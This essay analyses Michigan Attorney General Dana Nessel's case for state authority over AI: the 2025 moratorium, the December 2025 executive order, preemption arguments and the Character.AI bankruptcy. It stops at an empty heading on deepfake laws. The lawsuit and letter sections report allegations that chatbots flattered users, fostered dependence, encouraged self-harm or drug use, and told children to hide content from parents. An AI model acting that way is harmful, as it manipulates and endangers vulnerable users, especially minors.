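# Dana Nessel's case for state authority over AI and consumer protection

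## Nessel's office and the 2025 proposal to bar state AI laws for ten years

Dana Nessel, a Democrat, has been Michigan's attorney general since January 2019. Since 2025 she has argued, mostly in letters signed with other attorneys general, that Congress and the White House should leave states free to make and enforce their own laws on artificial intelligence. She began making this argument in May 2025, when House Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years.

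Michigan limits its attorneys general to two four-year terms, and Nessel's second ends at the start of January 2027. On November 3, 2026, voters elected Eli Savit, a Democrat and the Washtenaw County prosecutor, to succeed her over Doug Lloyd, the Eaton County prosecutor, according to FOX 17's *Democrat Eli Savit to win Michigan’s attorney general race, AP projects* (2026).

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf. Much of this work relies on consumer protection statutes, which prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. These are laws of general application, meaning that they apply whatever technology a business uses. A company that lies about its chatbot can violate one even if the statute predates chatbots. Other state laws regulate only AI. Colorado's AI Act, for instance, singles out systems that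 it classifies as high-risk.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail where the two conflict, and Congress can also forbid the states to regulate a subject. Congress usually replaces the state rules it removes with federal ones. The 2025 proposal was a moratorium, a ban for a set period, and it included no federal rules for AI companies. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, considered this a real legal difference. He wrote in *Policy analysis* that preemption commits the federal government to a policy of its own, and that the moratorium looked like a fallback for lawmakers who did not have one.

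### What the House amendment barred

The House Energy and Commerce Committee, chaired by Republican Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, put the moratorium into that year's budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate could pass by simple majority. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, as IAPP reported in *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the measure, printed the text in its *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). Under section 43201(c), "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce", for ten years, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The ban applied to enforcement, so legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but states could not have enforced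 them during that period. The definitions were broad. An automated decision system included any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that issues a score or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making", which would cover much software that few people call AI.

A "rule of construction" exempted some laws from the ban. States could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI. They could also impose requirements under a generally applicable law if the law treated AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions. The House also added an exemption for provisions that carry criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told IAPP the change was meant to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material.

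The exemption for general laws matters most to Nessel's case because it covers the statutes her office uses every day. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of the moratorium's chief defenders, told a House hearing that states would remain free to use consumer laws that do not target AI. Michael Richards (2025) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce likewise wrote that state attorneys general could still enforce consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws against AI "just like any other digital tool". The law firm Kelley Drye, which had no evident stake in the moratorium, also did not think the drafters meant to touch neutral consumer statutes (*Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*).

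The House text joined the conditions for exemption with "and". Read literally, it required a law to meet all of them, including that its main purpose be to ease the way for AI, and no consumer protection statute has that purpose. Supporters read the conditions as alternatives. A court might well have agreed, or have held that an ordinary fraud law does not "regulate" AI in the first place. But even Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, two policy scholars who favored the ban, wrote in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) that they expected lawsuits over the words "regulating" and "comparable functions". General laws would probably have survived, but companies under investigation would have had a new defense to raise.

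More than 140 civil rights and consumer groups wrote in their own letter that, without AI-specific transparency rules, state regulators would often find it virtually impossible to see enough of a system to enforce even general laws against it. That is probably too strong, since attorneys general can demand documents in an investigation. But they need to suspect something before they investigate, and the disclosures these rules require can give them a reason to.

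### The attorneys general's letter

On May 16, 2025, while the bill was still in committee, 40 attorneys general wrote to the leaders of both chambers. The offices of Tennessee, Colorado, New Hampshire and Vermont led the effort, according to the Tennessee Attorney General. Michigan joined, but the letter was a joint one, so its wording can't be attributed to Nessel alone. The signers came from 37 states, the District of Columbia and two territories, and included Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia. Colorado's leading role is a little surprising because its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had just endorsed a federal moratorium.

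The signers argued first that the states stood to lose hundreds of existing and pending laws. Recent state AI laws had dealt with AI-made explicit images, deepfakes (AI-generated images, video or recordings that pass for real people) in political campaigns, and AI-driven spam calls and texts, as StateScoop reported in *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject ‘irresponsible’ state AI law moratorium*. Others required companies to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI. The signers also included parts of broader state privacy laws, such as a consumer's right to opt out of certain automated decisions and a company's duty to assess the risks of profiling people. This was one of their better-founded worries. Zweifel-Keegan had already reached the same conclusion from the moratorium's text alone. Nineteen states then had comprehensive privacy laws, most of them with provisions on automated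 decisions, and he expected the moratorium to block those provisions but leave the rest in force.

The signers also objected that the bill proposed no scheme to replace or supplement the state laws, "leaving Americans entirely unprotected from the potential harms of AI". "Entirely" is an exaggeration, because federal law would still have applied, and so, most likely, would state fraud and civil rights law. The signers could fairly say that the ban would have removed protections written for AI and supplied no others.

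They then argued that Congress had been slow to respond to the harms of social media and the collection of personal data, and that the states had stepped in, with attorneys general doing most of the enforcing. They saw AI as the next case in this pattern.

The letter's signers conceded that AI raises national security questions that are properly federal. They said they would welcome a federal partner, and they recalled an earlier letter in which attorneys general had recommended a federal framework that state officials could help enforce. They objected to losing state law before a federal framework existed, when none was in prospect.

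In a press release that day, the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Joins Coalition Opposing Moratorium to Prohibit State AI Regulations* (2025), Nessel called it "irresponsible and dangerous" to strip states of the power to act, "especially in the absence of any federal protections", and said that Congress should work with states, not against them. Most of this repeats the coalition's view, but "especially" suggests that the lack of federal rules is not her only objection, so she would presumably also oppose some bans that came with federal rules. The coalition's complaint that the ban offered nothing in exchange does not commit its signers to that position. Her emphasis is also more practical than the coalition's. She speaks first of scammers and "bad actors", the everyday targets of a consumer protection office, and her release points to Michigan's limits on AI in election campaigns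 and to a deepfake bill then before its legislature.

### Whether a slow Congress is a reason for state law

One argument for leaving states free to regulate AI is that it is already harming people, and state legislatures can respond sooner than Congress, which takes years.

Privacy is the best evidence for the claim about Congress. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, called it the nearest precedent for the moratorium fight because states had filled gaps in federal law for years while federal lawmakers, particularly Republicans, pushed to preempt the state laws. But in May 2025, the same month as the letter, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove sexually explicit images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones. The House had passed it by 409 votes to 2. Congress can evidently act on a narrow harm that nobody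 wants to defend, though its record on general rules for an industry is much worse.

Congress's slowness is as good a reason to want a faster Congress as it is to want state regulation. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, held both views. In remarks that Stocktonia carried, he said he would have preferred a national debate about guardrails to "50 different pieces of legislation", "but Congress isn't doing it". Congressional delay is a good reason to let states act in the meantime and not to suspend their laws before a federal law exists, but that reason ends once Congress has acted. Anyone who wants to keep state laws after that, as Nessel seems to, needs a separate argument about what states do better.

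The moratorium's supporters replied that the ban would give Congress time to write one national rule. Richards called it "breathing room". Guthrie told a lunch audience in June that "we're not going to substitute something with nothing" and that the pause needed to last only until his committee had produced a federal standard, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025). Obernolte hoped for a federal law in "months, not years".

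Obernolte also told the House hearing that state legislators who had written privacy laws felt "a creative ownership" over them, and that their resistance had helped stop a federal privacy law the year before. He expected the same to happen with AI. If he was right, state lawmaking is partly responsible for federal delay, so the states cannot cite that delay as an independent reason to pass more laws.

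Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on the same committee, remembered the privacy bill differently. Trahan (2025) told her colleagues that technology companies had lobbied against it and Republican leaders had killed it, and she saw no reason why a ban on state laws would make Congress braver. Carnegie's account partly supports Obernolte, since it attributes the failure of recent privacy bills to disagreement over preemption. But the members who insisted on overriding state law did as much to defeat those bills as the people who resisted doing so.

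The larger problem with the reply is that the text did not contain the plan its defenders described. Section 43201(c) did not require Congress to write a standard, and under its terms the ban would have lasted ten years whether or not Congress passed one. Companies that wanted relief from state rules would have had it without giving up anything in return, so they would have had little reason to negotiate.

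Some supporters of the ban saw no need to replace the state laws. Thierer urged a "learning period" in his testimony to a House subcommittee on May 21, and argued that existing law already dealt with AI's harms. He and Frazier answered the charge of "preemption without protection" by pointing to the 1990s, when Congress overrode state rules on telecommunications and internet taxes and left the field mostly free. The internet tax moratorium began in 1998 with a term of three years, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. Overriding state laws without replacing them is a coherent position and may be good policy, but it is also what the attorneys general said the ban would amount to.

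### The Senate vote

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, rewrote the provision so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they enforced AI laws. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it could stay in a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was a greater obstacle. Her state had passed a law to protect artists from AI imitations of their voices and images. In May she had said that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it passed a preemptive law of its own, which was also the attorneys general's argument. Late in June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. She then abandoned the deal and, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell of Washington, moved to strike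 the provision.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* noted that only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Cruz voted to delete his own proposal. The margin may overstate opposition to the ban, since its supporters had no reason to keep voting for it once it was lost.

Axios reported in *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) that Republican senators who opposed the moratorium valued their own states' AI laws and also objected to putting popular internet grants at risk. Only the first reason relates to Nessel's argument. Seventeen Republican governors and the conservative Heritage Foundation also opposed the moratorium, so nobody can say how many votes the letter from the 40 attorneys general changed.

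Obernolte's later remarks better support the complaint about an empty exchange. In February 2026 he said that the moratorium "was never intended to be a long-term solution" and that preemption and federal regulation need to come at the same time, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). By June he and Trahan, who had fought him over the ban, had drafted a bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

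Hopes for a federal law within months were not met. In September 2026, more than fourteen months after the vote, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills and were still working on them, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Supporters of the moratorium can answer that Congress would have moved faster if it had passed, which can't be tested. But if the House text had become law, states would have been unable to enforce most of their civil rules for AI during those fourteen months.

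## The second attempt at a ban, the executive order and the dispute over fifty sets of rules

Republicans tried again less than five months after the Senate vote. On November 18, 2025, President Trump posted that "overregulation by the States" was threatening growth and called for "one Federal Standard", as JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported. Two days later, Republicans in Congress tried to put a ban on state AI laws into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. Congress treats that bill as one it has to pass, so members attach measures that might fail alone. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had gone through the defense bill.

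The sponsors published no text of the proposed ban, so the attorneys general had to object to it without knowing whether it would spare their consumer protection statutes. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, thought the rush might mean that the ban would resemble the summer's moratorium.

### The November letter and the defense bill

Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on November 25 through their national association, NAAG. They came from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah led the effort (NAAG, 2025), and Michigan signed. Colorado, which had helped lead the May letter, did not sign this one.

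The signers warned of scams, of AI that distorts reality for its users, and of harmful conversations with children. The state laws they listed included limits on rent-setting algorithms, and many were of the kinds cited in May. They again asked Congress to work with the states on federal rules.

The Alpena News' *Nessel pushes back on potential state AI law ban* carried a release from Nessel's office, much of which is not her own wording. Its opening nearly matches that of the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul Pushes Back on Potential State AI Law Ban* (2025), though Wisconsin's attorney general said only that the coalition had "opposed" the summer ban, while Nessel said it had "successfully opposed" it. In the part that is her own, she said that "every possible avenue should remain open to shield people from [AI's] harms" and that restricting the states weakens their responsibility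 to protect the public.

Nessel had stressed the absence of federal protections in May, but in this release only the text around her quotation mentions it. If every avenue should stay open, state law should remain available even after Congress acts, a position she had only hinted at in May.

The provision failed within two weeks. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) noted that Democrats had fiercely opposed the provision, as had several Republican lawmakers and governors. StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* reported that negotiators released the bill without the ban and that Trump said he would issue a "ONE RULE" executive order.

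### What the executive order directed

Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on December 11, 2025. In it, he called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and told federal agencies to act against conflicting state laws until Congress adopts one.

He gave the Justice Department 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job would be to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. The list had to include laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution.

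States on the list would lose "non-deployment" funds, meaning money for purposes other than building networks, from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program, which pays for internet connections. Trump also told agencies to consider withholding other discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws unless those states promised not to enforce them. Ted Cruz had tried a similar threat in the Senate that June, but he was asking Congress to approve it.

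Two other steps involved independent regulators. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, had 90 days to explain when that ban overrides state laws on AI output. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, but only after Commerce published its list.

The order's exception for child safety applies only to the law that Trump told two advisers to draft for Congress. That law would preempt conflicting state laws, but he told them not to propose preempting lawful state rules on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety statute, or the Commerce Department from listing one.

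Colorado's AI Act is the only state law that Trump singled out. It required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which includes a system's unintended worse effects on a protected group. For example, a lender's model might never consider race and still turn down Black applicants more often. Trump objected that avoiding such differences "may even force AI models to produce false results".

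If a model predicts loan defaults accurately, adjusting its predictions to even out approval rates between groups may make them less accurate. But unequal results can also come from bad data, in which case correcting them makes the model more accurate. And a decision to refuse a loan is neither true nor false, so a state can regulate the decision without requiring a model to produce false output.

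### Why the order cancels no state law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, treaties and federal laws precedence over state law, and an executive order is none of these. Agencies can sometimes displace state law with their own regulations, but only with authority from Congress.

For this reason, Trump's order relies on lawsuits, grant conditions and a request for legislation. The law firm Baker Botts explained in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* that even Commerce's list would not invalidate any state law. The government would still have to sue and win a court order, and states could enforce their laws until it did.

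The Justice Department may find it hard to win on the two grounds that Trump listed first. One is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. Courts have long held that the Constitution limits such laws even where Congress has passed nothing, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bars the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs. Nearly all the affected farms were in other states, but effects outside California were not enough to invalidate the law. The second ground is that a state law conflicts with existing federal regulations, few of which deal with AI. Trump also allowed suits on any other ground, which LawAI, a legal research institute, took to cover any theory the department could devise.

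### What the order has produced

The Justice Department formed its task force on January 9, 2026. It was the only agency to meet its deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group. By June, Commerce had published neither its list nor the broadband notice, three months after they were due. The communications commission's deadline runs from the publication of that list, so it had not started to run.

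In April the Justice Department moved to join a suit against Colorado by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that this was the department's first intervention against a state AI law. The Justice Department (2026) alleged that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintended disparities while exempting algorithms meant to increase diversity. The case had the closest link to Trump's order, but it did not test his main argument for the order, the patchwork objection that differing state rules burden companies that operate nationally. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* pointed out that the department's complaint did not discuss effects on other states, and that its press statement did not mention the task force.

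No court decided whether the Colorado law was valid. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who told the court that legislators might replace the law before it took effect on June 30. Legislators did replace it, with a statute that relies mainly on notices to consumers, explanations of adverse decisions and human review, and is considerably less burdensome for companies, according to the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado without a ruling. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed, since a rewrite was already being considered when the department stepped in.

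The Justice Department did less well in Minnesota, which enacted a ban in May 2026 on AI "nudification" tools, software that makes fake nude images of real people. After xAI sued, the department told the court that the ban reached further than federal law and warned about heavy state rules, but took no side on whether to block the ban, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. The judge refused to block the law while the case went on, partly because xAI had waited until days before the ban took effect to sue, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), published by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in September. He left the First Amendment question for later.

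The FTC released its statement on July 1, almost four months late and only as a proposal. It argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* pointed out that Colorado had already replaced the law by then. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, objected that the commission cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. The phrase "to the extent it conflicts" also leaves a court the hard task of finding an actual conflict with the federal ban on deception.

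In March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework in which Trump's advisers asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* called the framework "thin on details".

Michigan does not appear in the order. S&P Global named Colorado, Illinois and New York as likely targets early in 2026. The Minnesota case is the closest to Michigan's concerns, because Michigan also has a law on sexual deepfakes. But Michigan's law, as Nessel's office describes it, punishes people who spread the images and lets victims sue. Minnesota's law bans the tools, which demands more of AI companies and gives them more reason to go to court.

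Federal pressure can discourage states from passing AI laws even without a court order, because a legislature that fears losing broadband money may decide against a bill that no court would have struck down. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws that year, and suggested that federal efforts might have reduced the number of states passing such laws without greatly reducing the number of laws.

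### What states might do better

The case for state authority is that states respond faster, know local harms and can try out different rules. Nessel's own statements are too brief to develop any of these points, so readers have to assemble the argument from the coalition's letter and from events.

Minnesota best supports the argument that states can act quickly. A year after the TAKE IT DOWN Act dealt with the publication of fake sexual images, Minnesota targeted the software that makes them. Its legislators thought Congress had not done enough, and they could act without reopening a federal law. This reason for state lawmaking still applies after Congress passes a statute, as Nessel's "every possible avenue" requires.

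Local knowledge is a weaker reason. A chatbot that encourages self-harm does so in Michigan and Ohio alike, and a federal agency could learn about it as easily as a state one. States have a better claim where the harm depends on local markets or state institutions, as with rents and elections. Complaints from residents can also alert state attorneys general to a scam early.

The case for letting states experiment depends on what they regulate. An article in Lawfare argued that states can usefully try different rules for AI as long as each governs its use within its own borders, for example in local services. Rules that change the underlying model are less suited to such experiments because they also affect people in other states. Colorado's legislature revised a contested law quickly, which is a point in favor of states. But the original never took effect, so nobody learned whether it would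 have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost.

### The case for one rulebook

Daniel Castro, a vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, made the opposing case on November 24, 2025, the day before the attorneys general's letter. The foundation is a think tank that favors light regulation of technology. Michigan News Source later contrasted his article with Nessel's statement, but he was not replying to her. The outlet also said she wanted states rather than the federal government to regulate AI, although the letter she signed asked for federal rules as well.

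Castro (2025) argued in *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* that a general-purpose technology should not have "50 different state rulebooks". He compared AI to aviation, trucking and food labeling, where Congress has set national rules. He accused advocates of looking for the friendliest legislature and using it to govern everyone else. He also thought only Congress could weigh national security and competition with China.

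These are respectable reasons. The Carnegie Endowment reviewed how Congress had dealt with earlier technologies and found three main purposes behind preemption: to keep conflicting laws from fragmenting a national industry, to stop outlier states from imposing their preferences on the rest, and to draw on federal expertise. Castro's argument contains all three. His comparisons help him less, because federal agencies write detailed safety or labeling rules in each of the fields he mentions. Those examples support replacing state AI rules with federal ones, but give little support to banning state rules before federal ones exist.

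The White House and the Michigan Chamber of Commerce both emphasized the cost of separate state rules. Trump wrote in his order that state regulation "by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which he considered especially hard on start-ups. In *Chamber encouraged by Trump AI order calling for national policy framework* (2025), the Chamber predicted "confusion, compliance challenges and higher costs for businesses and developers" if states kept regulating AI without federal action.

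Neither of them gave a figure, nor did Castro, who wrote of "enormous compliance burdens". S&P Global counted 145 state AI laws in 2025, but the number of laws is a poor guide to cost. A limit on deepfakes in election ads, for example, requires little of a company that makes hiring software. Laws that differ also don't necessarily conflict. If one state requires a notice and another doesn't, a company can usually comply with both laws by giving the notice in both states.

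The relevant cost is the extra amount companies pay because state rules differ, compared with what they would pay under one national rule. Colorado's rewrite made compliance much cheaper without changing the number of states that regulate AI, so some of what companies call a patchwork problem is an objection to strict rules. A strict federal law would bring back the compliance costs that Colorado removed. Companies can also avoid much of the patchwork by following the strictest state's rule everywhere, but then one state's legislature sets policy for the country. That loss of national control seems to me the better objection to state regulation of how models are built, and it does not depend on estimates of legal bills.

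### Whether existing law is enough

Castro's other main argument is that existing law already covers much of what people call AI harm. He wrote that discrimination is illegal whether a company decides "using AI, Excel, or a dartboard". Like the moratorium's defenders, he would let states keep enforcing their general laws but stop them from dictating how the technology is built.

Castro accepts that Nessel's office should be able to pursue an AI company under the same statute it would use against any other business, and this concession helps her case. In October 2026 eight attorneys general took a similar approach when they sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts, without needing an AI statute. They alleged that the company had violated laws on unfair and deceptive practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement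 playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. Federal enforcers can also use general laws, and in November the Justice Department created a separate task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

The same point weakens her claim that restricting state AI laws would leave the public exposed. If general statutes already cover the worst conduct, she has to show what AI laws add. Her best example is disclosure. A company that never claims its chatbot is human may not have deceived anyone under a general statute, and a rule requiring the company to say that the chatbot is a machine cannot be technology-neutral. Castro's position on such rules is unclear. He says that states may regulate uses of AI, but he also opposes laws that protect people "only if a robot wrongs them". It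 is also unclear whether he would accept much of what the attorneys general listed in November.

His concession also weakens his case for a single rulebook. Because state consumer laws and the judges who apply them differ, the eight suits against OpenAI could end in eight different rulings on what a company may say about the safety of the same product, even if no state had passed an AI law.

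## How the office has used consumer law on chatbots, deepfakes and harm to children

Michigan is not one of the nine states suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that Republicans hold the attorney general's office in all of the October states except Arizona. Nessel has mostly worked on AI through joint letters and court filings, and her largest contribution to consumer law came from a case about the price of insulin.

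### How a consumer statute applies to a chatbot

The OpenAI suits are still a good example of how a consumer protection statute applies to an AI product. An attorney general first has to identify a business practice, which here is mainly OpenAI's marketing. The company told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe.

The attorney general then has to show that the practice was deceptive or unfair. For deception, the states allege that OpenAI's safety claims did not match the product it sold, citing cases in which they say ChatGPT encouraged suicide or gave dangerous medical advice. They also cite whistleblowers as evidence that the company should have known of the dangers.

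An unfairness claim can cover harm that involves no false statement. The states allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent on its models, which a company could do without lying to anyone. Such a claim is probably harder to prove than one about a false statement, because a judge would have to decide how much flattery is excessive.

If the state wins, a court can order the company to stop and can usually impose fines. Settlements can go further, and states won $942 million from Meta on similar claims, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI*. But a judgment binds only the company that lost. OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users and wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but it is right that a lawsuit is a poor way to write rules for an industry.

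### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI, which former Google researchers founded in 2021, lets people create and talk with AI characters, some of which present themselves as therapists or doctors. Several states, including Illinois, began investigating the company after a 2024 lawsuit alleged that its chatbots had sexually exploited a child and contributed to his suicide. The investigation found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) added that the chatbots had encouraged children to use illegal drugs and to hide content from their parents.

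Consumer law easily covers a chatbot that falsely claims to have a medical license, since attorneys general have long pursued people who make the same claim. The company could argue that its users write the characters and know they are fictional. That defense is weaker for children, whom the company barred from open-ended chats in 2025.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and planned to sell its assets. Two days later, 40 attorneys general, including Nessel, filed a notice with the bankruptcy court in Delaware. Nessel announced it in *Attorney General Nessel Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explained that the notice was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection. The states told the court that any sale had to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", and they reserved the right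 to object later. They were particularly worried that a buyer could remove the company's limits on minors, because those limits were voluntary.

Under federal bankruptcy law, a bankrupt company that has promised not to sell its customers' personal information can sell it only in a way consistent with the promise, or with a judge's approval after a privacy ombudsman is appointed. To approve the sale, the judge must find that nobody has shown that it would violate other laws, including state laws. The states said that Character.AI had made such a promise, and the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman at their urging.

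They had less success with the terms of the sale. At an October 30 hearing, the judge indicated he would overrule objections from a coalition of states to the bidding rules, according to Rijo's *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (2026). The states had also set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data, but the model contract the company filed on November 5 included none of them, as Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reported.

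Later that month the company signed a contract with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm formed the day before Character.AI chose it as lead bidder. This contract did include assurances from Character.AI about consent, age checks and minors, but they would expire when the sale closed. The deal also depended on a court order allowing the transfer of users' chats without their further consent, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026).

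Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia, again including Michigan's, then objected to the sale. Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company had linked the chats to internet addresses and, for users it had flagged, to risk scores.

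The coalition mainly argued that "State law bars the Debtor from selling Character.AI users' personal information" (quoted in Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). It also argued that the platform could not change hands without the safeguards required by "state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws". The states' case therefore relied on laws written for AI as well as general law, and the 2025 moratorium would probably have stopped states from enforcing the civil provisions of the companion-chatbot laws.

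The states asked the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information from the sale. He approved the bidder after learning that its backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Character.ai announced on December 2 that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) stated that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, but that other users' information would move with the platform. The company expected the court to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. State regulators were still pushing back before the hearing, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

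The states deserve some credit for the exclusion of minors' accounts from the sale. This was much of the minimum they had asked for, and the sale still included those accounts in late November. But the company did not explain the change, and the ombudsman was also examining the sale, so the states may not have been the only cause.

The exclusion is also narrower than the states' request, which was to protect chats that users had written as minors. Some of those chats may be in adult accounts, either because the user has since turned 18 or because they lied about their age.

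Adults gained less. The states had complained that a buyer would not have to honor requests to delete data. Character.AI replied that this was not a sale to a data buyer, and that chats were moving so that people could keep using their accounts. This is reasonable, since many users would not want to lose their characters and chat histories. The company also said in a press release that the buyer was committed to high privacy standards. That is weaker than a condition in a court order, but a state could sue for deception if the buyer makes the same promise to users and breaks it.

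The bankruptcy filings concerned what would happen to the children's data after the alleged harm. They did not settle whether Character.AI had broken the law in how it treated the children.

### Letters on child abuse images and chatbots

Nessel asked Congress to act on AI well before the fight over preemption. In September 2023 she joined a letter from attorneys general in 54 states and territories about AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Urges Congress to Study Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described three kinds of image: new images of children who have been abused, images of real children who have not been abused, and images of children who do not exist.

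Images of the last kind are the hardest for the law to cover. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down parts of a federal ban on computer-made child pornography, partly because such images can be made without involving a real child. The signers asked Congress to set up a commission and to extend existing restrictions to explicitly cover AI-made material. In her own statement Nessel said that laws "must catch up to the technology", so she saw existing law as insufficient for this harm and wanted Congress to help.

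In December 2025 Michigan signed another letter, to 13 companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character.AI's owner. The attorneys general of Pennsylvania, Massachusetts, West Virginia and New Jersey led the group of 42 that sent it, according to Inside Investigator. The group was concerned about "sycophantic" chatbot answers, which flatter users or reinforce their negative emotions, and "delusional" ones, which the letter defined as false or likely to mislead. It cited suicides and a murder among the harms that chatbots might have contributed to.

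The attorneys general asked for safety tests, warnings to users, outside audits and a procedure for recalling harmful models. They gave the companies until January 16, 2026, to commit to changes and warned that inadequate safeguards "may violate our respective laws". Those laws included criminal ones, since many states make it an offense to encourage someone to commit a crime.

The letter's definition of a delusional answer is too broad to serve as a legal standard. It would include every factual mistake, and a company does not necessarily deceive its customers when its chatbot gets a date wrong. Most consumer statutes also don't specifically require the outside audits or recall procedures that the letter requests. An attorney general can obtain these in a settlement, or a legislature can require them. The signers instead used the threat of enforcing general consumer law to seek the kind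 of rules that an AI statute would contain. This is quicker than legislation, but a company can ignore the letter, and no legislature votes on its demands.

### Michigan's deepfake laws

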